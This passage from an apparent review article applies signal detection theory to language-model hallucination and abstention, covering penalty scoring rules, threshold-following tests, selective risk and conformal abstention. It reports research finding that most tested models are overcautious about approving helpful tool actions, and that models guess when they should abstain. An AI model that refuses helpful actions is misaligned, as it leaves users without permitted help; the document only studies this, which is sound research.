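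The floor therefore depends on both what the model has learned and how often it answers. A model that output "I don't know" for every unfamiliar person would make none of these errors, but its output would no longer resemble the training text, so *δ* would be large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after this stage.

Later training could make the criterion stricter, but most tests reward a looser one. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. The review does not measure how much of current models' guessing comes from these scoring rules. Measuring that would require training models under different rules, and the paper includes no such experiment.

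### A scoring rule that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and penalising errors to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *q*, answering earns more than declining on average when

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* > *t*. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9.

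No fixed criterion suits every threshold *t*. GPT 5.2 was right on 88% of the questions it said it could answer and 54% of the others. If it uses only that signal, it should therefore answer just the "yes" questions when *t* is between 0.54 and 0.88, and decline every question when *t* is 0.9. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering just the "yes" questions is best when *t* is between 0.82 and 0.96.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and *t* for abstaining. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the original rule, so both rules have the same threshold.

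The revised version tested four leading models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports their scores on the penalty scale:

| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Declining every question would have scored zero, so each model would have done better with a much stricter criterion, however good its signal was. At a threshold of 0.9, even the best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, implies wrong answers to between 11% and 20% of the questions. The scores don't show how much better a model could have done by choosing more carefully which questions to answer, because they combine the number of attempts with their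 accuracy.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten and an accuracy of 57%, the highest recorded on the benchmark at the time. It therefore declined only about one question in twenty, which suggests a very lenient criterion. We can't calculate *d'* or *c* from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the declined questions the model would have got right.

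### Warning a model about risk

Servajean and Servajean tested whether a warning moves the criterion. They used the same three two-choice tasks as in their study of M-ratio: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted "the" from it. One prompt described a high risk in choosing the first response, another described a high risk in choosing the second, and a third didn't mention risk. Each model judged about 10,000 sentences or more under each prompt. The distance that *c* moved between the two warnings was:

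| Model | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Deleted "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.56 | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-Medium | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Each model gave a response less readily when it was risky. *c* differed significantly in 25 of the 27 comparisons between prompts, always in the appropriate direction. On the positive-or-negative task, GPT-5's *c* was 0.25 without a warning and 0.93 with a warning about the second response. With GPT-5's *d'* of about 3.2, this shift would reduce correct uses of the risky response from 91% to 75% and incorrect uses from 3% to 0.5%.

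Sensitivity usually stayed about the same, but it differed clearly in four of the 27 comparisons, by 13% to 41%. Three of these involved GPT-5, so some of its largest shifts in criterion came with a change in sensitivity.

GPT-5 moved its criterion far more than the two small models that Cacioli told to be cautious, whose *c* moved by at most 0.11. Reasoning may explain part of its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which ran in a non-reasoning mode. The experiment can't show whether any model moved its criterion by the right amount, because the prompts described the risk but did not quantify it. The models also could not decline to answer, so they could only shift from one answer towards the other, which may be easier than saying that they don't know.

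### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Moon tested whether open models follow the *Nature* version of the scoring rule when the prompt states it. The main set had 12 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from three stages of training in each of four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The models answered 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA.

With the threshold set at 0.75, all 12 models scored between −0.23 and −1.08 on the penalty scale, worse than if they had declined every question. Moon then used half of the questions to compare the effect of the threshold with the effect of wording. Adding one line that told the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line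 and by 5.5 points without it.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9 if its estimate of being right stays the same. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%.

A model might fail to follow the rule because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. The prompt showed a model its own answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct, stated the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. An answer with an 80% chance of being right should pass a threshold of 0.5 and fail one of 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.037. When the prompt left out the question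 and answer, the average was 0.18, and the three Tulu 3 models scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Some models can therefore compare two numbers but don't do so when the prompt includes the question and their answer.

Larger models sometimes did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when Moon supplied the probability, but its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold increased from 0.5 to 0.9. OLMo 2 32B scored above zero under the rule, at 0.33. Moon also cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

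The small models did have a useful signal. Moon had each model answer every question, converted its P(True) into a probability of being right and kept the answers above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 kept 46% of the answers, 71% of which were correct. When the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% of the questions, so their criterion had become far too strict. Moon's threshold achieved 39% of the gain that perfect selection would bring, compared with 11% for the models' own decisions.

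The advantage mostly disappeared at stricter thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, the outside policy achieved only 10% of the possible gain and was not clearly better than the models' own decisions. The weak signal seems to matter more at that threshold than the choice of criterion.

### What counts as an abstention

Moon also asked whether the models declined the right questions. If a model declined 100 questions, for example, Moon compared them with the 100 questions whose answers had the lowest P(True). For every 100 questions declined, the models gave up about 7 more correct answers than they would have by declining those with the lowest P(True). This suggests they did not use all the information they had.

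This result depends on how the researcher identifies abstentions. Moon's main grader, a language model, read each reply in full. It found that the model declined to answer in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies, and that another 7.7% contained no attempt at an answer but didn't say so at the start. A simpler grader looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. It found almost no abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 or SmolLM3, so the comparison with P(True) was possible for only four models. For those four, the number of extra correct answers given up rose from about 10 per 100 to 30 per 100.

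The main grader is more reliable, matching hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample, compared with 84% for the simpler one. But the comparison has another weakness, because a model may give one answer when it must respond and a different one when it may decline. When Moon used only questions on which the answer stayed the same, the 7 extra correct answers fell to about 1. When Moon scored each reply by its own answer, they rose to 15. The evidence that these models ignore the stated threshold is much stronger than the evidence that they decline the wrong questions.

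### Reluctance to act

Models that are too ready to answer factual questions can be too cautious in other decisions. Dong and colleagues built a test called FlipAct, which describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. A rule calculates the correct answer. It places the situation at *v* on a scale where 0 is the goal, and the tool moves it by *m*:

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + m|$$

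The tool is worth using if Δ*U* is positive. Suppose a humidifier adds 2 to *v*. In a very dry room, where *v* is −2, Δ*U* is 2. In a dangerously wet room, where *v* is 3, Δ*U* is −2. The model needs the same information about the tool in both cases, and only the state of the room changes the answer.

Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to how often each model answered yes at each value of Δ*U*. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, and the criterion is the value of Δ*U* where the curve crosses 50%. Unlike *c*, this criterion has the same zero for every model, so it shows whether a model is too cautious by the rule's standard.

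Of the 21 models that answered without written reasoning and had a well-measured criterion, 18 were too cautious, saying yes less often than they should have. The typical model approved only about half of the helpful actions. Part of this caution was a preference for the word "No". Reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake, showed that this preference explained nearly all of the caution in four of 16 models. The other twelve were still cautious after accounting for it.

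The strength of the evidence also had little effect on the models' answers. None reliably answered yes more often to an action with a Δ*U* of 3 than to one with a Δ*U* of 1. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of 2.18 and −1.10, so the first was far too cautious and the second too ready to act.

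Across 18 models, the criterion on FlipAct was almost uncorrelated (−0.01) with *c* on the When2Call tool test, so caution on one did not predict caution on the other. A criterion measured on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about the criterion on another kind, and may be equally weak evidence about the criterion on questions about rare subjects.

### Which interventions leave sensitivity alone

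When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a copy of itself shifted towards acting, the trained model's criterion moved from 2.33 to −2.11, while the slope changed only from 0.47 to 0.55, within the margin of error. Accuracy on held-out FlipAct questions rose from 60% to 64%. When they trained the model on correct labels instead, the slope rose to 1.09, accuracy rose to 78%, and the criterion moved close to zero.

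Pushing every model towards acting is a poor way to correct their criteria. When Dong and colleagues shifted the activations of five models in that direction on five benchmarks, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 cases. When they used 50 labelled examples per benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the shift, it fell in only one. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked about as well, so correcting a criterion can be simple.

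Moon found that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, also changed the model's overall level of confidence more than its ranking of answers by confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by an average of 9 points across the four families, while AUROC changed by at most 0.016. A fixed confidence threshold would let more errors through after such training, and raising the threshold would undo most of that increase.

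Other kinds of training improve sensitivity. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* scores many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. A copy earns two points for a correct answer it said it knew, none for a wrong answer it said it knew, and one point otherwise. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy barely changed, from 43% to 42%, and the hit rate stayed at 58%. The false-alarm rate fell from 50% to 23%, raising *d'* from 0.20 to 0.93. *c* also rose, from −0.1 to 0.3, so the model became better at recognising its errors and somewhat stricter about saying it knew an answer.

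Teaching a model to move its criterion on request was harder. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or decline according to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other values. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Training on four thresholds largely fixed this ordering, and the model answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But in both versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 0.75 made the model answer more than 90% of the questions. As with the refusal tuning by Cheang and colleagues, a model can learn to decline without learning a general rule for when to do so.

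### Are models stricter about rare subjects?

Searches in December 2026 found no test showing that a model's criterion becomes stricter for rare subjects. A higher refusal rate would not be enough to show this, because refusals can also rise when accuracy falls. If the threshold passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of errors, as in the earlier example, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% raises the share of questions declined from 32% to 68%, with no change in the threshold or the signal. For the same reason, Jung and Gonen's finding that refusals about rare concepts track refusals about invented ones is not enough to show a stricter criterion.

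A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right wouldn't need a stricter threshold for rare subjects, because its estimates would fall. Moon's results suggest that P(True) doesn't fall far enough. Moon used TriviaQA to fit a conversion from P(True) to probabilities, then applied it to PopQA, which has more obscure subjects. A threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of the answers, but fewer than three quarters of these were correct, so the policy scored worse than declining everything. Fitting the conversion on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the policy too cautious. The two sets also differ in style, so rarity may not be the only cause.

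*Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects by popularity, measured by the number of facts listed for each in the Wikidata database. It measured precision, the share of a model's statements that were correct, and recall, the share of the reference facts it produced. The effect of popularity varied between GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. For Llama, precision stayed between 51% and 54% and recall between 6% and 8% in all three groups, so there was no sign that it withheld more statements on obscure subjects. But precision and recall both depend on a model's knowledge as well as on how readily it answers, and Wikidata counts are a poor guide to how often a subject appears in training text.

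Moon's data could support a more direct test. The 500 PopQA questions include 50 from each tenth of the popularity range, and Moon has released both the models' replies and the answers they gave when they had to respond. Researchers could use these to calculate hit and false-alarm rates for common and rare subjects at the same stated threshold. The estimate for the rarest tenth would be imprecise, because a model that got 15% of those 50 questions right would give only seven or eight correct answers.

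## What the curve implies for abstention policies

An organisation that can't rely on a model to move its own criterion can set one from outside by withholding every answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. The relevant measure for users is then the selective risk, *R*, which is the share of errors among the answers they see. *R* depends on the base rate as well as the ROC curve.

### From hit and false-alarm rates to risk

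If a share *p* of a model's answers are correct, the correct answers that pass the threshold make up *pH* of all its answers. The errors that pass make up (1 − *p*)*F*. The selective risk is therefore

$$R = \frac{(1-p)F}{(1-p)F + pH}$$

The denominator is the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers.

Suppose confidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and its mean is 0 for errors and 1.5 for correct answers, so *d'* is 1.5. The model gets 80% of common questions and 20% of rare ones right:

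| | Common, threshold 1.5 | Rare, threshold 1.5 | Rare, threshold 3.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.013% |
| Coverage | 41% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Selective risk | 3% | 35% | 3% |

In the first two columns, *d'* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.75, so neither sensitivity nor criterion has changed. The risk is still about eleven times higher in the rare band. Writing it as odds shows why:

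$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{F}{H}$$

The first factor rises from 1/4 to 4 between the bands. To keep the risk the same, the ratio of false alarms to hits must therefore be 16 times smaller, which only a very strict threshold achieves. With a threshold of 3.65, the model would give users about 32 correct answers and one error out of 10,000 rare questions, and withhold nearly 1,970 other correct answers.

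A better signal would discard far fewer correct answers. Keeping half of the correct answers in the rare band at a risk of 3% would require a *d'* of about 2.6, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97 instead of 0.86.

### The best threshold under stated costs

Equal risk in both bands is not always the right aim, because it ignores the value of the correct answers that the model withholds. Under the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, an answer is worth giving if its chance of being right exceeds a stated level, *t*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with confidence *x* is right are

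$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f_c(x)}{f_e(x)}$$

where *f_c* and *f_e* are the heights of the two bell curves at *x*. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical this confidence is of correct answers than of errors. For two equally wide curves it equals exp(*d'x* − *d'*²/2). Setting the odds equal to *t*/(1 − *t*) and solving for *x* gives the best threshold:

$$x = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln b}{d'}, \qquad b = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

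With *t* at 0.75, the best threshold is 0.56 for common questions and 2.41 for rare ones. The gap of 1.85 standard deviations equals ln(16)/*d'* and is the same for every *t*. A weaker signal requires a larger adjustment, so the gap would be 3.7 if *d'* were 0.75 in both bands.

At this value of *t*, an error costs three points and a correct answer earns one. For 1,000 questions in each band, the two thresholds give roughly these results:

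| Band | Threshold | Correct answers given | Errors given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.56 | 662 | 58 | 490 |
| Common | 2.41 | 146 | 2 | 140 |
| Rare | 0.56 | 165 | 231 | −530 |
| Rare | 2.41 | 36 | 6 | 17 |

The best single threshold for all 2,000 questions is about 1.48. It scores 300 points in total, compared with 506 for the two separate thresholds, and it still loses points on the rare questions.

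One threshold is enough if confidence is calibrated within every band. An answer with a raw confidence of 0.56 has a 75% chance of being right in the common band but a 16% chance in the rare one. If the system converts raw confidence into these probabilities, a single cutoff at 75% gives each band its own raw threshold. Calibration over all questions together doesn't ensure calibration within each band, as Moon's failed transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA suggests.

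Calibration also can't make up for a signal that rarely identifies an answer as very likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared a calibrated confidence filter with a learned selector on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. When answers needed at least an 85% chance of being right, the filter let through only two, both correct. The selector answered 20.9% of the questions, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong. The selector lost its advantage on 500 questions from Natural Questions, where it scored worse than the filter at the same threshold, even though the filter gave only one answer and that answer was wrong.

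### When a stricter threshold stops helping

The slope of the zROC determines whether raising the threshold can bring the risk as low as an organisation wants. Consider three signals with an AUROC of 0.82, in a rare band where 20% of answers are right. For the signal with a slope of 1.3, confidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 among errors, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 among correct answers. The signal with a slope of 0.77 has the two spreads the other way round. The table gives the selective risk at each hit rate:

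| Correct answers kept | Slope 0.77 | Slope 1 | Slope 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% | 9% | 25% | 42% |
| 5% | 1% | 12% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 6% | 39% |
| 0.1% | under 0.01% | 2% | 45% |

With a slope of 1 or less, stricter thresholds drive the risk towards zero, and it falls faster when the slope is lower. With a slope above 1, the risk falls to a minimum and then rises, because errors have the wider distribution and eventually outnumber correct answers at the highest signal values. For the signal with a slope of 1.3, the minimum risk is about 38%, at a threshold of about 3.3, where the model answers just over 1% of the questions. In the common band, the same signal could reach a risk of about 4%.

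Hughes (2020), in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve for the Joint Assessment*, describes the same pattern in disease forecasting, where one minus the selective risk is called the positive predictive value. When the spreads differ, this value rises over some thresholds and falls over others. With a slope above 1, it eventually drops below the base rate as the threshold increases, so the highest-scoring cases are less likely to have the disease than a randomly chosen case.

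A minimum risk of error also means the best policy may be to decline every question. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) proves that when the spreads differ, there may be no finite cutoff that minimises the weighted errors. For the signal with a slope of 1.3, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 6.6, so no answer in the rare band has more than a 62% chance of being right. If the penalty rule requires 75%, the model should decline every rare question, however confident it is.

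This problem may be hard to see on an ordinary ROC plot. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulated radiologist ratings, divides the difference between the means by the difference between the standard deviations. The curve visibly dips below the diagonal when the absolute value of this ratio is below 2. In the example the ratio is 5, so the plot would look normal even though the risk can't fall below 38%.

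### Why very high confidence can be a reason to decline

A single confidence threshold is optimal only if higher confidence always makes an answer more likely to be right. When the slope is not 1, that is false somewhere on the scale. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the rule with the most hits for a given false-alarm rate puts its threshold on the likelihood ratio, not on the raw score.

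When the slope is above 1, the likelihood ratio rises with confidence, peaks and then falls, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence is between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and confidence is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5 and standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 2 for errors. If an answer must have at least a 50% chance of being right, the model should answer when its confidence is between 0.31 and 3.69. About 2.3% of its answers lie above the upper limit, and nearly 70% of those are wrong.

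The benefit is often small. In this example, the upper limit reduces the risk only from 33% to 32%. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) compares a single moving criterion with a moving likelihood ratio. It notes that the usual index *d_a* can understate the best possible discrimination, especially when the means are close and the spreads differ.

The two-sided rule also relies on the part of the bell curve with the least evidence. When the slope is below 1, the rule has the model answer when its confidence is extremely low. With a slope of 0.77 and a required chance of 75% in the rare band, the model would answer when confidence is below −6.8, almost seven standard deviations below the mean confidence of its errors. No sensible organisation would adopt this policy, which follows only from assuming that the wider curve keeps its shape that far out.

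An upper limit needs the same scrutiny. An eighth of the answers still passed the strictest threshold Cacioli used to estimate slopes, so the fitted lines provide little evidence about the top 1%, where risk is lowest in the example.

A different explanation for the same confident errors would call for a different policy. Suppose a tenth of errors have the same distribution of confidence as correct answers, as in the earlier example of a bent zROC. In the rare band, the risk would then level off at about 29% and not rise again, so an upper limit on confidence would remove correct answers without reducing the risk. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to grade the most confident answers and check whether their error rate rises near the top. With 10,000 answers, the top 1% contains only 100, so an error rate of 38% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

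### Risk floors in practice, and adding a probe

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found a minimum risk in real data when they tested signals based on token probabilities and semantic entropy on Ministral 8B's answers to biomedical questions. No threshold on these signals brought the error rate down to 15% while leaving a useful share of questions answered. When they tuned a threshold to meet a strict error target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

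For semantic entropy, part of the cause is that the model repeats some errors in every sample, as Qwen3-4B did on TriviaQA. Even the strictest threshold accepts these errors, along with the correct answers that never vary. The resulting risk depends on the base rate. If 30% of correct answers and 5% of errors are the same in every sample, the lowest possible risk is 4% in a band where 80% of answers are right, and 40% in a band where only 20% are right.

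Phillips and colleagues added a probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and combined it with each entropy signal using logistic regression. The signals shared only part of their information, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.54. Neither was consistently better at detecting errors on TriviaQA:

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
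| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Averaged over the four models, the combination generally improved the trade-off between risk and coverage and the match between target and actual error rates. It also lowered the minimum risk for Ministral on the biomedical questions. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three question sets, where adding the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets.

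That exception matters for rare facts, where accuracy is also low. The probe reads the model's hidden state at the prompt, before the model writes an answer, so it may mainly separate common questions from rare ones and add much less information among rare questions. Phillips and colleagues did not group questions by rarity, so this is an inference.

### One threshold for groups of different difficulty

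*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied a single abstention threshold in older image and text classifiers. It used five datasets in which a classifier can learn a misleading shortcut, such as linking fluid around the lungs with the tubes doctors use to treat it. Abstention raised average accuracy on all five, but often did much less for the group on which the classifier was least accurate.

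On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half of all cases raised the classifier's accuracy from 65% to 75% in its worst group and from 77% to 95% in its next-worst. If the two groups had differed only in base rate, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, the odds of being right would have grown by the same factor in both. They grew by a factor of 1.6 in the worst group and 5.7 in the other, so the signal itself was weaker in the worst group.

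On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell as the threshold rose, because the classifier tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A similar reversal could occur in a language model on questions that produce many associated errors.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal methods use marked questions to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They don't assume bell curves, but they require new questions to come from the same mix as the marked ones.

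Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, first choose how many questions the model should answer. To answer 40%, they set the threshold so that about 40% of the marked answers pass. They then count how many of the correct answers pass and calculate a lower limit on accuracy:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \;\geq\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

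Here *n* is the number of marked questions, *c*/*n* is the model's accuracy on them, 1 − *α* is the chosen coverage and 1 − *β* is a lower limit on the hit rate. This is almost exactly *pH* divided by coverage, or one minus the selective risk, with a small allowance for sample size. The derivation uses the accuracy on the marked questions as the true accuracy, so the limit is only approximate when there are few marked questions.

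The guarantee may not hold within each band. If common and rare questions are equally frequent in the example with a *d'* of 1.5, a threshold of 1.5 gives an overall risk of 12%, but the risk is 3% on common questions and 35% on rare ones. If users begin to ask mostly about rare subjects, the overall risk will rise above 12%.

Guarantees also differ in which error rate they limit. Xu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, which limits the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. In the rare band, that chance is only 5% at a threshold of 1.5, because the model declines most questions. A system could therefore meet a 6% limit even if more than a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

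A weak signal also limits how useful a guarantee can be. Xu and colleagues trained a signal on how strongly the layers that store much of a model's factual knowledge change its hidden states. On simple questions about Wikidata, its AUROC for Gemma-3-4B was 0.82, compared with 0.71 for a signal based on token probabilities. Across six datasets, an average of 25% of the answers that passed were still wrong, although this was the best result among the methods they compared. They also trained their signal on marked answers from each dataset, which most of the methods in the main comparison did not use.

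### Thresholds by band and what they cost

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate thresholds solve this problem. The researchers used ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and allowed an error rate of at most 10%. They chose thresholds using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard.

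A single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty groups never exceeded it for either model. Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which alone might have produced the effect, so they repeated the test using another model's confidence. The single threshold then exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials across three models, and the separate thresholds did so in 2% to 7%.

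Their full method aims to keep every group within the limit at the same time. It divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups, and a question that doesn't pass its own group's threshold can still pass a broader one, which the researchers set using only the questions left over. With no change in the mix of questions, this made the models much more cautious:

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, full method | Risk, one threshold | Risk, full method |
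|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 48% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 48% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 8% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

For every 100 questions, the full method prevented about five of Qwen's errors but also withheld about 32 correct answers. That is a reasonable trade only if an error does more than six times as much harm as a refusal.

These groups are based on difficulty rather than rarity, and a risk limit would be harder to verify for bands of rare questions. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10% takes at least 29 answers that pass the threshold, even if all are correct, and a 3% limit takes at least 99. At the threshold of 3.65 in the first example, only about one rare question in 300 passes, so collecting 99 passing answers would require marking about 30,000 rare questions.

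Open-ended questions may be harder still. When Salem and colleagues tried to set thresholds for TriviaQA, their method abstained on every question, however many graded examples they supplied. Thresholds can also stop working when the prompt changes. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step on ARC, the old threshold produced an error rate of 20%, twice the limit. A new threshold reduced the error rate to 7% but also reduced coverage from 67% to 36%.

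### Asking the model to decline

An organisation without access to a model's probabilities can ask the model to decline or set a threshold on its stated confidence. Zong and colleagues compared these policies on PopQA, and used the model's best guesses after it declined to count the correct answers each policy withheld. They also tested their own prompt, I-CALM, which asks for the model's confidence, gives guidance about honesty and announces a payoff for each outcome. For GPT-5 mini, the results were:

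| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

Telling the model to say "I don't know" gave the lowest risk, but mostly by making the model stricter about when to answer. Assuming the two bell curves are equally wide, *d'* was 1.1 for this policy and 1.3 for the threshold on stated confidence. The instruction's effect is also hard to predict, since it made Llama-3-8B decline 99.8% of questions.

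I-CALM was slightly worse than a simple threshold for GPT-5 mini, although it was better on average across the three models. Its prompt set payoffs of 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for declining, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 70%. However, only 64% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were correct. Like the models in Moon's tests, GPT-5 mini did not become strict enough for the payoffs.

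### Routing questions before scoring the answers

Chauhan recommends sending questions that nobody can answer to a search tool, or refusing them, before checking confidence in an answer, because confidence signals fail on these questions. Combining the signals did not solve the problem, since no choice of weights produced an AUROC above 0.61. Chauhan did not build or test such a router.

A router has its own hit and false-alarm rates, and its usefulness again depends on the base rate. Suppose 2% of questions are about things that don't exist, and the router catches 90% of these but also diverts 5% of ordinary questions. Nearly three quarters of the questions it diverts would then be ordinary. The mistake does little harm if those questions go to a search tool, but much more if the user receives a refusal. Such mistakes are likely if a router behaves like the most cautious models Jung and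 Gonen tested.

Routing by rarity is easier to set up because it needs only a subject's page views, and it may sacrifice less than it seems. With a *d'* of 1.5 and a required 75% chance of being correct, the best threshold in the rare band lets through only 36 correct answers and 6 errors per 1,000 questions. Sending the whole band to search therefore gives up very little, provided that more than 75% of the search tool's answers are right.

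### Matching the policy to the failure

The right policy depends on what has changed between the common and rare bands:

| What changes on rare subjects | Suitable policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy falls | A stricter threshold for the rare band, or one threshold on confidence calibrated within each band | Many correct answers withheld |
| Confidence also shifts by the same amount on all answers | The same, with the rare band's threshold moved by the size of the shift | Enough marked rare answers to measure the shift |
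| The signal separates right from wrong less well | A second signal, or search | Marked answers for training, or extra time per question |
| Some errors are as confident as correct answers | A signal from a different source, such as a probe or a second model | Access to hidden states, or another model to run |
| The question has no answer, or its subject doesn't exist | Routing before scoring | Some ordinary questions diverted |

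A threshold can't compensate for a very weak signal. If *d'* fell to 0.5 in the rare band and answers still needed a 75% chance of being right, the best threshold would pass only about one correct answer in a million, so the organisation might as well send every rare question to search.

Conformal abstention can set the threshold in the first two cases, but only if there are enough marked questions from the rare band. An upper limit on confidence makes sense only if the error rate on marked answers rises again at the top of the scale.
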